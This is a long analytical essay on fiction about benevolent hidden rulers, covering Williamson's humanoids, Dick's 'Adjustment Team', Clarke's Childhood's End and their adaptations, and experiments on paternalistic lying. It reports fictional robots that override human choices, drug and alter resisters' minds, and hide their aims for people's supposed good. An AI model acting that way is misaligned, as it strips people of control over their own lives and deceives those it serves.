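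This is a real person's response to real paternalism, so the story has some value as psychological evidence. But it is only one person's response, and Williamson could hardly have remembered the crib. He made the connection long after writing the story. He had spent two separate years in psychoanalysis and still called himself a Freudian, so he was likely to look for explanations in his infancy.

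His working habits point more directly to conviction. Williamson told McCaffery that he always started with a theme and then found characters and a plot. For this story he had an old fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior to him, and he was writing just after Hiroshima, when inventions made with good intentions looked likely to end badly. The theme in his notes was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive." If he worked in his usual order, he planned for his characters to be miserable before he invented the Underhills.

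Libertarians have since adopted the story. William Stoddard wrote an appreciation of it, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which put the story in its Hall of Fame in 2018. He treats it as an example of how science fiction authors comment on one another's work. If Williamson was answering another author, the obvious candidate is Asimov, whose laws the Prime Directive closely resembles. Asimov thought that engineers would build in safeguards, but in Williamson's story the safeguard ruins everyone's life. If so, Underhill's resistance is part of an argument between writers as well as a guess about people.

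Williamson was not much of a libertarian himself, though. He told McCaffery that he valued individual freedom and expected it to shrink, but also that Western society had exaggerated it and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

He also believed that fiction nearly always needs conflict, and that the best of it comes from individuals at odds with their society. This may explain why Underhill fights, but not why he loses, since either surrender or victory would resolve the conflict.

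### Campbell's suggestion

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, who liked and bought it. Campbell then advised him to look into the work of Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher who was studying what he believed were powers such as telepathy. The idea that people might develop such powers intrigued Campbell. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and, for a few days, half believed them.

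The sequel ran in *Astounding* in three parts from March to May 1948 as "...And Searching Mind", and came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The serial's title completes the title of the earlier story. Together they mean that people with idle hands can search their minds, which is a much more hopeful idea than anything in the earlier story.

Clay Forester, the new hero, is a physicist in charge of a secret weapons project when the humanoids reach his planet. They shut down his research. When his wife, Ruth, complains of boredom, they give her a drug that erases her memory and leaves her placidly happy. Forester joins a band of misfits with mental powers, among them a little girl, Jane Carter, who can teleport. According to Schlock Value's *The Humanoids* (2021), he struggles to believe in these powers because he can't explain them scientifically. He eventually finds an explanation,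 and he and Jane set off for Wing IV to change the Prime Directive.

The longer form made the revolt much bigger. Underhill and Sledge make one attempt, with a gadget on a kitchen table. Forester has allies, a hideout in a cavern, and several narrow escapes as he tries to destroy a new brain the humanoids are building. A three-part serial needs an opposition that lasts three issues, which accounts for much of the fighting in *The Humanoids*. Counting revolts in fiction without allowing for this would overstate how rebellious people are.

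More is hidden in the novel than in the story, although everybody can see the takeover itself. The president's trusted military aide turns out to be a humanoid in disguise. Frank Ironsmith, a clerk on Forester's staff, has privileges that nobody else has, such as smoking and riding a bicycle, and Forester eventually learns that Ironsmith has been helping the humanoids.

### Who wins

In some summaries of the novel, people defeat the robots by mental power. McCaffery assumed this ending when he asked Williamson whether Campbell had inspired it. Williamson said Campbell had come up with the idea, but then described an ending in which the robots win.

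In the book, the humanoids do win. Forester's powers fail him because they don't work for hateful or destructive purposes. The humanoids capture the other rebels and alter their minds. Forester meets the humanoids' inventor, called Mansfield in this version, who kindly explains why they are a blessing. Forester remains unconvinced, so they treat him against his will. He wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist and finds that the rebel leader is now an enthusiast too. Jane Carter is leaving for the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets for people and humanoids to settle. Williamson told John Tibbetts in *Wonder's Child*, an October 1983 interview, that the humanoids used a drug to make anyone who resisted childlike and robotic, and meant to carry their directive to other galaxies.

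It is harder to say whether this is a happy ending. Williamson told McCaffery that he had been partly convinced nothing could destroy perfect machines, so he had planned for the humanoids to acquire the mental powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone. He meant the ending to be a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people who had been made to think they were happy. He admitted that it came out ambiguous. He recalled that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way.

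Readers still disagree about how to interpret the novel. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of the 1996 edition, finds it more hopeful than the story. Worlds Without End's *The Humanoids*, a reader's review, suggests that either Forester has realized his hatred was a delusion or the humanoids have brainwashed him.

The confusion comes from the point of view. Forester's thoughts would normally show whether he really approves, but the humanoids have changed them, so his account would read the same whether or not the paradise were real. The hopeful reading has some support, since Mansfield is likeable, Ruth has recovered her mind, and Ironsmith's bicycle suggests that the humanoids can relax their rules for people they trust. But the tragic reading is better, because Forester heard the best case for the humanoids and rejected it, and he changed his mind only after they had operated on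 it. Sledge made much the same recovery in the 1947 story, where it was clearly a bad outcome.

So Forester shouldn't count as a character who accepts benevolent rule. When the two men say they are happy at the end of their stories, Underhill is lying and Forester means it, but Forester's sincerity is even weaker evidence than Underhill's lie.

Williamson preferred the first version. He told Tibbetts that it "said the same thing more effectively", but added that ambiguity was no great fault. He told McCaffery that "With Folded Hands" was his most successful story and probably his favourite, because it came out exactly as he wanted, even though the novel had sold better than anything else he wrote. In 1980 he published another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, where he tried to find an alternative to the novel's ending.

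### What Campbell liked to print

If Campbell strongly preferred stories in which humans win, as Asimov thought, he could have tilted a whole generation of stories towards revolt. In *The Early Asimov* (1972), Asimov recalled that Campbell liked stories in which humans prove superior to other intelligent species, even those with better technology. Asimov disliked this, and he left aliens out of his Foundation stories partly to avoid the problem. Campbell's advice to Williamson fits the pattern, since it offered people a power that the robots lacked.

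Williamson remembered a different preference, telling McCaffery that Campbell was strongly committed to fiction with a generally positive attitude towards technology and the future. An editor can satisfy both preferences in stories about aliens, but robots are technology, so wanting people to beat the humanoids conflicts with wanting technology to look good. Campbell seems to have wanted the people to win this time, since Williamson told McCaffery that Campbell came up with the idea of defeating the robots by mental power.

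The editor printed three stories that end with machines in charge, and together they count against any simple rule. In the first, from 1947, the machines win and life is no longer worth living. The blurb under its title gave away the moral, that serving people was good and protecting them was destruction. His editorial in that issue of Astounding Science Fiction, "Too Perfect Plastic", was about teflon, a plastic so resistant to everything that manufacturers could hardly mould it. A few pages later Underhill tells a humanoid that it is too perfect. This may be a coincidence, but the editor plainly didn't mind the idea that perfection could be a defect. In the sequel, which he ran in 1948, the machines win again, despite his suggestion, and everybody seems pleased. In "The Evitable Conflict", which he ran in 1950, Calvin finds the rule of the Machines wonderful.

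Williamson seems to have accepted Campbell's ideas more readily than his suggested endings. When Williamson proposed some stories about engineers who make planets habitable, Campbell suggested that a few of the worlds could be antimatter, and followed up with long letters on the physics. Campbell's advice about Rhine similarly provided the idea for the mental powers in the sequel, which Williamson then gave to the robots as well.

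Three stories can't show that Campbell had no effect on how such plots usually ended. They are famous, and their authors were regular contributors whom he may have indulged. The list also leaves out the stories he rejected. By Williamson's account, Campbell dominated the field from 1938 to 1950, so writers had good reason to guess what he wanted before submitting anything. An unknown author with a story about contented people and kindly machines might have added a rebellion before sending it in.

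## Dick's "Adjustment Team" and the film that reversed it

Philip K. Dick was close to being that unknown author. He had been publishing for only two years when "Adjustment Team" appeared in 1954, and the story ends with a man thanking the hidden powers that run the world. Campbell had no say in it, because it ran in a short-lived rival magazine for which Donald Wollheim chose all the fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Orbit Science Fiction*. In George Nolfi's 2011 film adaptation, *The Adjustment Bureau*, the hero defies much the same powers and gets his way.

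This pair allows a fairer comparison than Asimov's or Williamson's. In both versions the managers are secret and mean well, one man discovers them by accident, and they threaten to alter his mind. The endings differ less than they seem to. Dick's hero is mostly frightened, while Nolfi's keeps the secret for years and fights only when he is about to lose the woman he loves.

### The dog barks a minute late

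"Adjustment Team", which Dick's estate reprinted in *The Complete Stories of Philip K. Dick Vol. 3* (1987), opens with a Clerk waking a dog. Part of the city, Sector T137, is due for "adjustment" at nine o'clock. Ed Fletcher, who works for a real estate firm there, must be at his office when it starts so that he changes along with everyone else. The dog, who also works for the managers, has to bark at 8:15 to bring a friend with a car who will drive Ed to work. But the dog falls asleep and barks at 8:16, which brings a life insurance salesman instead. Ed buys a $10,000 policy and reaches the office at about ten.

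He walks into the middle of the job. The sun goes out, the stairs crumble under his feet, and his colleagues are grey figures that fall to ash when he touches them. Men in white robes spot him, call for a "de-energizer" and chase him back across the street, where it is a sunny morning again. Over lunch he tells his wife, Ruth. She suspects he was afraid to face his boss and takes him back to the office to prove that nothing is wrong.

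Nothing seems wrong until Ruth leaves. Then Ed notices a desk that is too far to the right and a picture he has never seen. His boss, Douglas, is younger and thinner, with green eyes instead of black. Ed runs to a phone booth to call the police, and the booth carries him through the roof into the sky.

That call is the closest he comes to revolt, and he attempts it before he knows who is changing things or why. He finds out from the Old Man, a mild, white-haired figure with an immense map of sectors. The former Douglas was too infirm to risk buying a tract of Canadian forest. The new one will buy and clear it, uncovering anthropological remains that the managers have already planted there. Soviet, Polish and Czech scientists will come to see them, and one of the leading Soviet scientists will befriend a Belgian. Their letters will lead to an international society, scientists will put less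 effort into national research, and the tension between the blocs will "somewhat wane".

### What Ed is grateful for

Ed says he now sees that the managers know what they are doing, but he started agreeing before he heard any reasons. He had already asked the Old Man to consider him changed and said he was sure the adjustment had a worthwhile purpose. After the explanation, the Old Man wonders aloud whether to call in a team to deal with Ed, who offers to do anything if they won't de-energize him.

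The Old Man lets Ed go on condition that he tells nobody and convinces Ruth that he had a passing mental breakdown. If Ed breaks his word, he will suffer when he returns, as everyone eventually does. Ed had assumed that he was dead, so he must realize what kind of being the Old Man is. His promise under this threat is acquiescence, much like Underhill's assurance to the humanoids that he is happy.

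The last scene is harder to classify. Ruth has phoned the office, knows Ed is lying about his afternoon and suspects he spent it with another woman. He is about to give in when the dog barks and a vacuum cleaner salesman arrives and starts demonstrating his machine. Alone in the bedroom, Ed sits on the bed, lights a cigarette, looks upwards and says thank you. Nobody has told him to give thanks, and Dick describes his look as grateful.

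But Ed is grateful for help with a problem the managers caused, and he says nothing about world peace. He might feel the same towards a policeman who let him off with a warning. His other remark, "I think we'll make it", is a little warmer. If "we" means himself and the Old Man, he has begun to see himself as one of the staff, like the dog. He may be starting to accept the managers, but the threat is so recent and so complete that the story mainly shows acquiescence. Ed also never objects on behalf of his colleagues, whom the managers have remade without asking.

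Dick didn't need a revolt to finish the plot because a marital quarrel supplied the conflict. The explanation of how the world is managed comes late in a story of about 18 pages, and the remaining suspense is whether a bad liar can fool his wife.

Dick's convictions might have led readers to expect an angrier story. The novelist Norman Spinrad, who wrote the collection's introduction, lists freedom "ground down" for the sake of security, prosperity or order among the recurring themes of these early stories, and says that Dick spoke out against militarism at the height of the Cold War. Those two concerns conflict in "Adjustment Team", because the managers reduce the danger of war by interfering with everybody, and Dick lets them carry on. Genre convention explains little of that choice either, if Spinrad is right that Dick ignored the field's commercial conventions.

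A 1974 interview with Dick, excerpted in the same volume, fits the story better. He described paranoia as a leftover animal sense of being watched, probably by something that is going to get you. Ed behaves like an animal that has been caught and released. His reaction is believable, but it is better evidence about fear than about how people judge a benevolent ruler.

### The congressman and the dancer

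In the film, David Norris (Matt Damon) is a congressman from Brooklyn who has just lost a Senate election. While rehearsing his concession speech in a men's room, he meets Elise Sellas (Emily Blunt), a dancer, and they kiss. He then gives an unusually frank speech that revives his career. A month later, an agent named Harry, who plays the dog's role from the story, is supposed to spill coffee on David so that he misses his bus. Harry dozes off, so David catches the bus, meets Elise again, arrives at work early and finds strangers examining his frozen colleagues.

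The strangers belong to the Adjustment Bureau, which keeps people's lives in line with a Plan drawn up by someone called the Chairman. An agent, Richardson, tells David that he was never meant to see Elise a second time, and destroys the card with her phone number on it. If David tells anyone about the Bureau, it will erase his memory and personality. David keeps quiet. Three years later, he sees Elise in the street and pursues her despite the agents' efforts to stop him. A senior official, Thompson, then takes over the case.

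Thompson defends the Bureau by citing history. According to Westfahl's *Philip K., Diminished*, he says the managers brought mankind from hunting and gathering to the Roman Empire, then left people to themselves as an experiment, which led to the Dark Ages. The managers stepped back in and produced the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the Scientific Revolution. In 1910 they loosened their hold again, and the results were two world wars, the Depression, the Holocaust and a nearly fatal Cuban Missile Crisis.

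Westfahl objects that this history is extremely Eurocentric, since the Arab world made great progress during Europe's Dark Ages. It also leaves out the twentieth century's advances in medicine and civil rights. He still thinks Thompson has a point, because nothing in the historical record guarantees that people will do the right thing. But Thompson's evidence is two trials that his own organization ran, and David cannot check either. David answers by claiming a right to choose his own path, a reply that does not depend on the history being false.

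Thompson has more success when he brings up Elise. If she and David stay together, he says, David will never become president and she will never be a world-famous dancer and choreographer. He makes her sprain her ankle to show that he is serious. David leaves her at the hospital to protect both their futures. He treats her much as the Bureau treats him, deciding her future for her own good and hiding the reason.

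Eleven months later Elise is about to marry someone else. Harry, who feels guilty about what he has done to David over the years, teaches him to use the Bureau's doors, which open onto distant parts of the city. David reaches Elise before the wedding and tells her everything. She goes with him into the Bureau's headquarters to plead with the Chairman. Agents trap them on the roof, where they kiss, and Harry brings a revised Plan that is blank from that moment on. He speculates that the Chairman wanted people to fight for their free will all along.

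### The two men compared

| | "Adjustment Team" | *The Adjustment Bureau* |
|---|---|---|
| Who is managed | An office worker who happens to be near a plan about his boss | A politician whom the Plan intends for the presidency |
| What he loses | Almost nothing, except honesty with his wife | The woman he loves |
| What he is offered | His mind left as it is, and a lower risk of war | The presidency, and a great career for her |
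| What the managers threaten | To alter him, and to punish him after death | To erase his memory and personality |
| How he responds | He tries to phone the police, then swears silence and gives thanks | He keeps quiet, gives her up, then defies the Bureau |

The threats are too similar for fear alone to explain why one man submits and the other fights. The men differ far more in what they stand to lose. Ed gives up little by keeping quiet, because he can go home to the life he had that morning, while David would have to live without Elise. David's revolt may therefore be psychologically realistic as well as commercially appealing, and Ed might not have stayed so meek if the Old Man had taken Ruth away.

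The order of events in Nolfi's film supports this reading. David learns that strangers have altered his colleagues' minds, and lives with it. Westfahl notes that they turned his campaign manager from an opponent of solar panels into a supporter, the film's simpler substitute for the Canadian forest. David doesn't go to the newspapers about that or try to free his staff. He resists when the Bureau keeps him from one particular person, which suggests that he can tolerate being managed until he loses something he can name. Aurora Underhill likewise turned against the humanoids once they had taken her own pleasures.

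### Why Nolfi changed it

Nolfi chose that loss, however, and explained why in interviews when the film came out. In Den of Geek's *George Nolfi interview*, he estimated that Dick's story accounts for only 15 minutes of the film. He thought Dick had made Ed bland on purpose, so that readers would imagine the events happening to themselves. Nolfi thought a bland character wouldn't work in a big Hollywood film and would waste Matt Damon. He needed a man with flaws who discovers them and "through conflict with the antagonists changes and transforms".

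This is Brunetière's law in a screenwriter's words, and it made Dick's ending almost impossible to keep. If the hero has to grow by struggling against the managers, he cannot swear to keep quiet minutes after meeting them and go home relieved.

Nolfi's own interests, as well as commerce, shaped the change. He had first studied philosophy, planning an academic career, and he was attracted to the idea of a man in conflict with fate, where fate is a group of people. He bought the option on the story with his own money. In The Playlist's *George Nolfi Talks ‘Adjustment Bureau,’ ‘Bourne 4’ & Doing Sci-Fi*, he said that the theme of "grasping for your free will" came first, and that the studio barely interfered because his contract guaranteed his creative freedom. A studio turned the puzzle script *Hardwired* into the action film *I, Robot*, but Nolfi himself seems to have wanted a story of defiance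 from the start.

Nolfi recalled in Movie Mom's *George Nolfi of ‘The Adjustment Bureau’* (2011) that his producing partner suggested the romance, which makes David's defiance easier to believe. When a film depends on a man going against a higher power to be with a woman, he remarked in JoBlo's *The Adjustment Bureau director George Nolfi*, "you better believe it." He evidently did not count on viewers to believe in the defiance without the love, which suggests that people would not obviously rebel against just any hidden manager.

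Westfahl doubts that Nolfi's independence made much difference. He argues that a director has to follow the conventions of corporate filmmaking to raise money and recruit stars, so a film by one person still resembles the work of a committee. The relevant convention is that nothing is "more repugnant to Hollywood than heroes who do not control their own destinies." Dick was willing to suppose that people lack free will and that this may not always be bad, and his story leaves the system of adjustments running. Westfahl thinks the same pressure led Steven Spielberg to soften Dick's "The Minority Report". He points out that *A Scanner Darkly* (2006), a faithful film of a Dick novel, earned less than it cost to make.

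One flop is weak evidence for Westfahl's claim, and *Colossus*, which ends with the computer still in charge, is a counterexample. The claim is also hard to disprove, because Westfahl can attribute a studio's orders to convention and a director's free choice to convention that the director has absorbed. But Nolfi's remark about bland characters supports him on an important point. No executive had to forbid an ending like Ed's, because Nolfi already had a firm idea of what a big film needs. Writers who hoped to sell to Campbell similarly guessed at what he wanted.

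### The Chairman who disappeared

Nolfi first filmed an ending in which David and Elise meet the Chairman, played by a woman. He had made all the Bureau's agents men so that this would be a surprise. In Gizmodo's *Who’s the secret Chairman of the Adjustment Bureau?*, he said he came to see the scene as a mistake because he wanted viewers to bring their own beliefs about who the Chairman was. He also told Movie Mom he hadn't thought the original ending worked, and that the studio agreed.

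Nolfi shot the rooftop scene at Rockefeller Center four months after the main filming. He told JoBlo that he had kept back 8 or 9 per cent of his budget for additional footage and reshoots, and that the release had to wait partly because Damon had grown his hair for another film. But Shohreh Aghdashloo, who had played the Chairman, told the Los Angeles Times in 2013 that a nearly tearful Nolfi had said the distributor believed she couldn't play the role. The studio may have intervened more than he acknowledged while promoting the film.

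Even so, the reshoot is poor evidence that a studio forced an unwilling director to let the revolt end happily. Neither Nolfi nor Aghdashloo mentioned a version in which David loses or gives in. They disagreed about why the Chairman no longer appears on screen, not about whether the Chairman lets the couple go.

David's revolt is unusual because the Chairman consents to it. Nolfi told Movie Mom that the odd limits on the agents, who need hats to use the doors and lose track of people in the rain, foreshadow a Chairman who turns out to favour free will. David breaks the rules to appeal to the Chairman, who grants the appeal. He and Elise get a blank page, while the Bureau presumably goes on adjusting everyone else. David has revolted by escaping, but he has not overthrown anything, and if Harry's guess is right, he did what the Chairman had hoped.

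This outcome also suited a wide audience. Nolfi told Christianity Today that he had purposely avoided making a religious film, which is why he wrote about a chairman and agents. But many viewers would see God and angels anyway, and few of them would cheer for the overthrow of God. At a screening for Christians, Jews and Muslims, experts on all three religions said that free will was important in their faith. A Chairman who blesses the lovers' defiance lets such an audience side with both the rebels and the ruler. But one commenter under the Movie Mom interview called the film reprehensible for suggesting that God will relent if people only demand it.

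### A possible third version

"Gabe's Story," a 2002 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, would be useful here if it were certainly an adaptation of Dick's story. SFFaudio's *The Adjustment Bureau’s cheaper better cousin* recommends it as a truer version of the story, but notes that the script is credited to Dusty Kay, not Dick. The resemblance may be a coincidence or unacknowledged borrowing, so the episode can't count as a matched version.

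Its hero, Gabe, is a deliveryman with terrible luck who discovers that a bureaucracy is causing it. According to Theme Ontology's *Gabe's Story*, he strong-arms the officials into rewriting his fate. In the TV Tropes summary, he persuades them to let him decide it himself, then starts a new career and talks his wife into staying. Kay wrote a successful revolt for an ordinary man in a 22-minute episode, so such a story doesn't require a film star or a feature-length running time. But Gabe's managers had been making him miserable. Ed was the only one of the three men who had lost almost nothing to the people running his life, and the only one who thanked them in the end.

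## Clarke's Childhood's End and its two disclosures

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), people learn two secrets about the aliens who rule them. They soon get over the first, which does them no harm, but many kill themselves after the second, which means losing their children. The same rulers kept both secrets, so something other than the concealment must explain the different reactions.

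The aliens, whom people call the Overlords, rule openly. Their ships appear over the great cities during the race to send the first rockets into space, and within a week they announce that they are taking charge of international affairs. They hide only what they look like and why they have come.

### The Freedom League

Karellen, the Overlords' Supervisor for Earth, deals with only one human, Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Five years after the ships arrive, Karellen is promoting a world federation, and Stormgren receives its chief opponent, Alexander Wainwright, a clergyman who leads the Freedom League. The Portalist's *The 'Indifferent Stars' Control Earth in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* reprints their argument. More than five million of the world's two and a half billion people, about one in 500, have signed Wainwright's petition. He believes many others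 have doubts, but admits most people seem content to let the Overlords run the world.

Wainwright also admits that the Overlords have brought peace and prosperity, but he objects that a federation should come from within and that people have lost control of their own lives. The League detests the secrecy "above all". If Karellen has nothing to hide, Wainwright asks, why will he never show himself? Stormgren has no reply that would convince Wainwright, and sometimes wonders whether he has convinced himself.

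The League was a fairly standard invention. The critic Stephen Goldman, in *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord*, compares it to the Society for Humanity in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", and Stormgren's trust in Karellen to Susan Calvin's trust in the Machines. Clarke first drafted this part of the book in 1946, four years before Asimov's story appeared, so he probably didn't borrow the League from Asimov. Both writers may have used an opposition that readers already expected.

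According to the study guide SuperSummary, an extremist wing of the League kidnaps Stormgren. Karellen rescues him, and Stormgren realizes he was bait in a plan to identify the resistance's leaders. According to LitCharts' guide to *Childhood's End*, this only vaguely annoys him, but he begins to think about getting a look at Karellen. A physicist helps him work out that the supposed viewing screen in the room where he meets Karellen is one-way glass, with Karellen sitting behind it. Stormgren takes a flashlight to their next meeting to shine through the glass. There Karellen tells him that the Overlords will come out of their ships in fifty years.

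Years later Stormgren tells a reporter that his device failed. According to the plot summary in biblio-excerptise's *Childhood's End*, Clarke strongly hints that it worked and that Stormgren agreed with the Overlords that mankind wasn't ready for what he saw. So Stormgren keeps the secret because he thinks it should be kept, whereas Dick's Ed Fletcher kept his under threat. Clarke leaves some room for doubt about Stormgren, though. In *The Unity of Childhood's End* (1974), the critic John Huntington points to a passage where Stormgren wonders whether he resembles an Indian who tolerated British control and so helped to destroy his own culture.

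### A devil with a child on each arm

The Overlords have ruled for 55 years when they keep their promise to show themselves. By then war has ended, hunger, disease and crime have almost vanished, and machines do so much of the work that only people who want luxuries need a job. Karellen's ship lands on a plain in the middle of the United States, and he invites two children aboard. He walks out with the children sitting on his arms, and everyone sees that he looks like the Devil, with leathery wings, little horns and a barbed tail. SuperSummary describes the reaction as fear followed by rapid acceptance.

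Karellen had asked for fifty years so that people could get used to the Overlords, but the delay also changed the population. Anyone who was 20 when the ships came is now 75, and nobody under 55 has lived under any other government. Most of Wainwright's five million must be dead. Clarke mostly replaced the people who resented the secret with people who never had, so the calm reception doesn't show that those who resent a secret will forgive it in time.

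Karellen also staged the moment well. The crowd could see two unharmed children before it had time to think about his horns. David Samuelson (1973), in an essay also titled *Childhood's End*, calls Karellen's pose Christ-like.

People also had little choice, so some of those who seem to accept Karellen may only be acquiescing. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) attributes the lack of effective opposition to the Overlords' overwhelming power together with their apparent altruism. But if people had only been waiting for a chance to rebel, they would probably have reacted much worse when they saw that the Overlords looked like devils.

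Clarke also needed this acceptance for his plot. He expanded the novel from a novella, "Guardian Angel" (1950), which in Goldman's account ends when Karellen reveals himself. The horns were a last-page shock there, so Clarke didn't have to show a public reaction. In the novel, he had about 150 pages left to fill. He could have written a revolt, but he chose to keep the Overlords in charge and introduce a second mystery, which required people to calm down quickly. An exposure halfway through a book can give an author plot reasons to write acceptance as well as revolt.

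### What the Overlords came for

Samuelson finds mild anxiety, resentment and lethargy in the Golden Age that follows, which he attributes partly to a life without real suffering and partly to a feeling of inferiority. The Overlords have closed off space travel. "The stars are not for man," Karellen says in a speech that LitCharts recounts. Jan Rodricks, bored by a world without adventure, stows away on one of their supply ships. Others establish New Athens, an island colony where they hope to revive art and independence by living more simply.

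Then the children begin to change. Literariness' *Analysis of Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (2025) describes an infant who terrifies her mother by playing with a rattle without touching it. Soon nearly all young children have such powers, and they lose interest in their parents and siblings.

Karellen now explains that the Overlords serve the Overmind, a vast intelligence that many races have merged into. It sent them to keep humanity safe until human children were ready to join it. The adults can't follow, and they will have no more children. Karellen tells the adults that it might be most merciful to destroy them, as they themselves would a dying pet, but that he cannot do it. They may live out their remaining years as they choose.

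The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own. Many parents die or kill themselves, and the leaders of New Athens blow up their island with a nuclear bomb. The island had been a refuge from the Overlords, but Samuelson notes that they used it to observe the most gifted children in the first stages of the change.

The adults despair because nobody will inherit anything they do. They don't revolt, but that is weak evidence about whether they want to, since the change is happening inside the children and defeating the Overlords wouldn't stop it.

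### Why the second secret was worse

Time, habit and gratitude can't explain why people react differently to the two disclosures, because by the second they have lived under the Overlords longer and received more from them. If long service earned rulers forgiveness, the adults should have taken this news better than people took the sight of the horns.

People did have less warning of the second disclosure. They had known for decades that the Overlords would one day show themselves, but not that the Overlords had a hidden purpose. Still, even fifty years' notice seems unlikely to have reconciled parents to losing their children. It might have given them time to resist, or to stop having children.

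What people learned each time matters more. Once the shock of seeing Karellen's body passed, people could go on with the same work, families and plans. The Overlords' purpose, by contrast, took away their future and changed the meaning of the benefits they had already received. They had thought the peace was for them, but they learned that it had kept their species alive long enough to produce the children the Overmind wanted.

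Calvin could share the aim of Asimov's Machines, but the adults in *Childhood's End* can't share the Overmind's, because its success requires their extinction. It isn't clear that the Overlords' rule was benevolent. Huntington treats the children's change as progress that brings tragic loss. Goldman thinks many readers would prefer the Overlords' fate to the children's, since the children lose everything recognizably human and wipe out all other life on Earth. He also points out that the Overlords were protecting others, since humanity's new powers could have endangered the rest of the cosmos if the Overlords had left humanity alone.

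The Overlords had also lied. According to Samuelson, they first said they had come to prevent mankind from destroying itself, then said they were preparing its transformation for the Overmind, and finally admitted that they were studying the transformation for their own purposes. Wainwright was right to ask what Karellen was hiding. Karellen seemed to answer him by showing his body, which may have made people less likely to ask about anything else.

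Treating the suicides as a response to deception would still be a mistake, because parents who lost all their children in a natural disaster might despair in the same way with no one to blame. Together, the two disclosures suggest that people, at least as Clarke imagined them, react more to what a secret contains and when it comes out than to the fact that somebody kept it.

Both scenes come from the same book, so a change of author, medium or studio can't explain the difference. But the scenes serve different purposes in the plot.

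### The note on the copyright page

Clarke prefaced the novel with a warning that "the opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author," which makes it hard to explain the ending by his convictions.

Samuelson guessed that Clarke was uneasy about forcing readers to choose between the Overlords' lonely rationality and a mystical union with something like God. Clarke gave a simpler reason in a letter to the critic Thomas Clareson, which Goldman reports. He wanted readers to know that he still held the view of humanity from *The Exploration of Space* and other earlier works, in which the childhood of the race ends when the first spaceships reach Mars and Venus. The novel puts the stars out of reach, and according to Clareson its final sequence contradicts everything else Clarke had said about mankind's future.

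Clarke's note disowned only a claim about space travel. He left open whether he thought real people would welcome the Overlords or despair at their purpose. He can't have been disowning the whole book, because according to LitCharts he firmly believed in paranormal events when he wrote it. The children's powers were therefore closer to his opinions in 1953 than the ban on travel to the stars was.

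The note does rule out the crudest explanation, that Clarke let the side he agreed with win. Huntington calls Wainwright a religious fanatic and partly an object of satire, but also a spokesman for attitudes close to Clarke's own. Clarke gave Wainwright some of his own beliefs about independence and then had nearly everyone ignore him. A deeper conviction may still explain the outcome, since Huntington finds the same pattern in several of Clarke's novels, where technology takes mankind only so far and a higher power must do the rest.

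Genre convention explains the ending even less well. In *Wow Wait What Wow* (2012), Jo Walton describes a book that starts like a familiar story about the first moon rocket and then goes about as far from science fiction's standard future as possible. Walton sees the conflict as one between man and a plan, in which the plan wins. Editors' tastes are harder to judge as an explanation. Several editors, including Campbell, rejected "Guardian Angel", but the novella didn't yet contain the second disclosure.

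### Filling the second night

Syfy broadcast a three-part television version in December 2015. Its writer, Matthew Graham, said in TheWrap's *'Childhood's End' EP Matthew Graham* (2015) that it would be crazy to deviate from what Clarke had envisioned, but he gave the resistance a good deal more to do.

In his version Stormgren is a Missouri farmer and Wainwright is a media mogul whose League spreads distrust through social media. The League kidnaps Stormgren, Karellen exposes the plot to the whole world, and Wainwright is found hanged. The Overlords show themselves after only fifteen years, so most adults watching can remember life without them. The biggest addition is Peretta Jones, a devout Christian who has no counterpart in the novel. She confronts Karellen about his lies and shoots him, but Stormgren saves him, and she kills herself.

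Graham explained Peretta's origin in Paste's *Beginning of the End*. He had planned two parts, but Syfy wanted three, which left him with an empty middle part. He felt he couldn't write an episode in which "everyone's happy and gets along", so he went back to the book, found a page on the end of religion, and built her from it. He told Assignment X (2015) that Syfy had not asked for more action, but he had added some tension because four and a half hours of philosophical debate would have seemed slow.

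Graham needed something to happen on the second night before he had a rebel to make it happen. He also thought that people would not give up their religion as quickly as they do in the book. But he didn't believe that most people would fight. In Den of Geek's *Childhood's End*, he expected "pockets of resistance" and thought that people mostly do what they're told, like children. He sympathized with Wainwright, because people don't want to be mothered, but said in Calla Cofield's *'Childhood's End'* (2015) that he himself would take the gamble and have the Overlords. His rebels are therefore a poor guide even to how he thought people would behave.

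A reviewer in the University of York's *Childhood's End* could not tell what Wainwright was up to besides blustering, and complained that people gave up their conflicts except when the plot needed conflict.

Graham barely changed the second disclosure. The children go, no more are born, and the mayor of New Athens sets off the bomb. Graham told Paste that the ending took him the least work because he was just taking the story beats from the book. Its despair is therefore still only Clarke's guess about how parents would react.

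## Experiments on people lied to for their own good

Psychologists have staged a small version of the scene that Clarke and the other authors imagined. They have someone tell a participant a lie that might help, then reveal the lie and ask what the participant thinks of the liar. Participants mostly resent the liar unless they can see at once that the lie left them better off than the truth would have.

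Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives some standard examples of well-meant lies. A doctor plays down an illness to keep a patient from despair. The police tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a crash, when he died in pain. A teacher praises a student's gift for philosophy so that she will work harder. All are prosocial lies, meaning lies told to benefit someone else, but the liars are guessing at what will help, and the patient, for example, might have wanted time to settle her affairs.

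In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) used the term for prosocial lies whose tellers must make assumptions about what is in the hearer's interest. They contrasted these with "unequivocal" prosocial lies, which both sides know to be in the hearer's interest, and treated the two as ends of a scale. A covert benevolent ruler's lies are usually near the paternalistic end, because the ruler can hardly ask people whether they would like to be deceived without revealing the deception.

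### A coin flip with a stranger

*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reprints the team's seven experiments, which had 2,260 participants in all. In five of them, each participant played a game as a Receiver, paired with an anonymous Sender who knew how a coin had landed. Participants didn't know that the Sender was a computer. The Sender reported heads or tails, and the Receiver then picked one. Correct and wrong picks earned different prizes, but only the Sender knew what the prizes were.

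Afterwards the Receiver saw everything the Sender had known. The coin had landed on heads, so a Sender who had said tails had lied. The Sender's pay didn't depend on the result, and from the second experiment on, the researchers told Receivers this.

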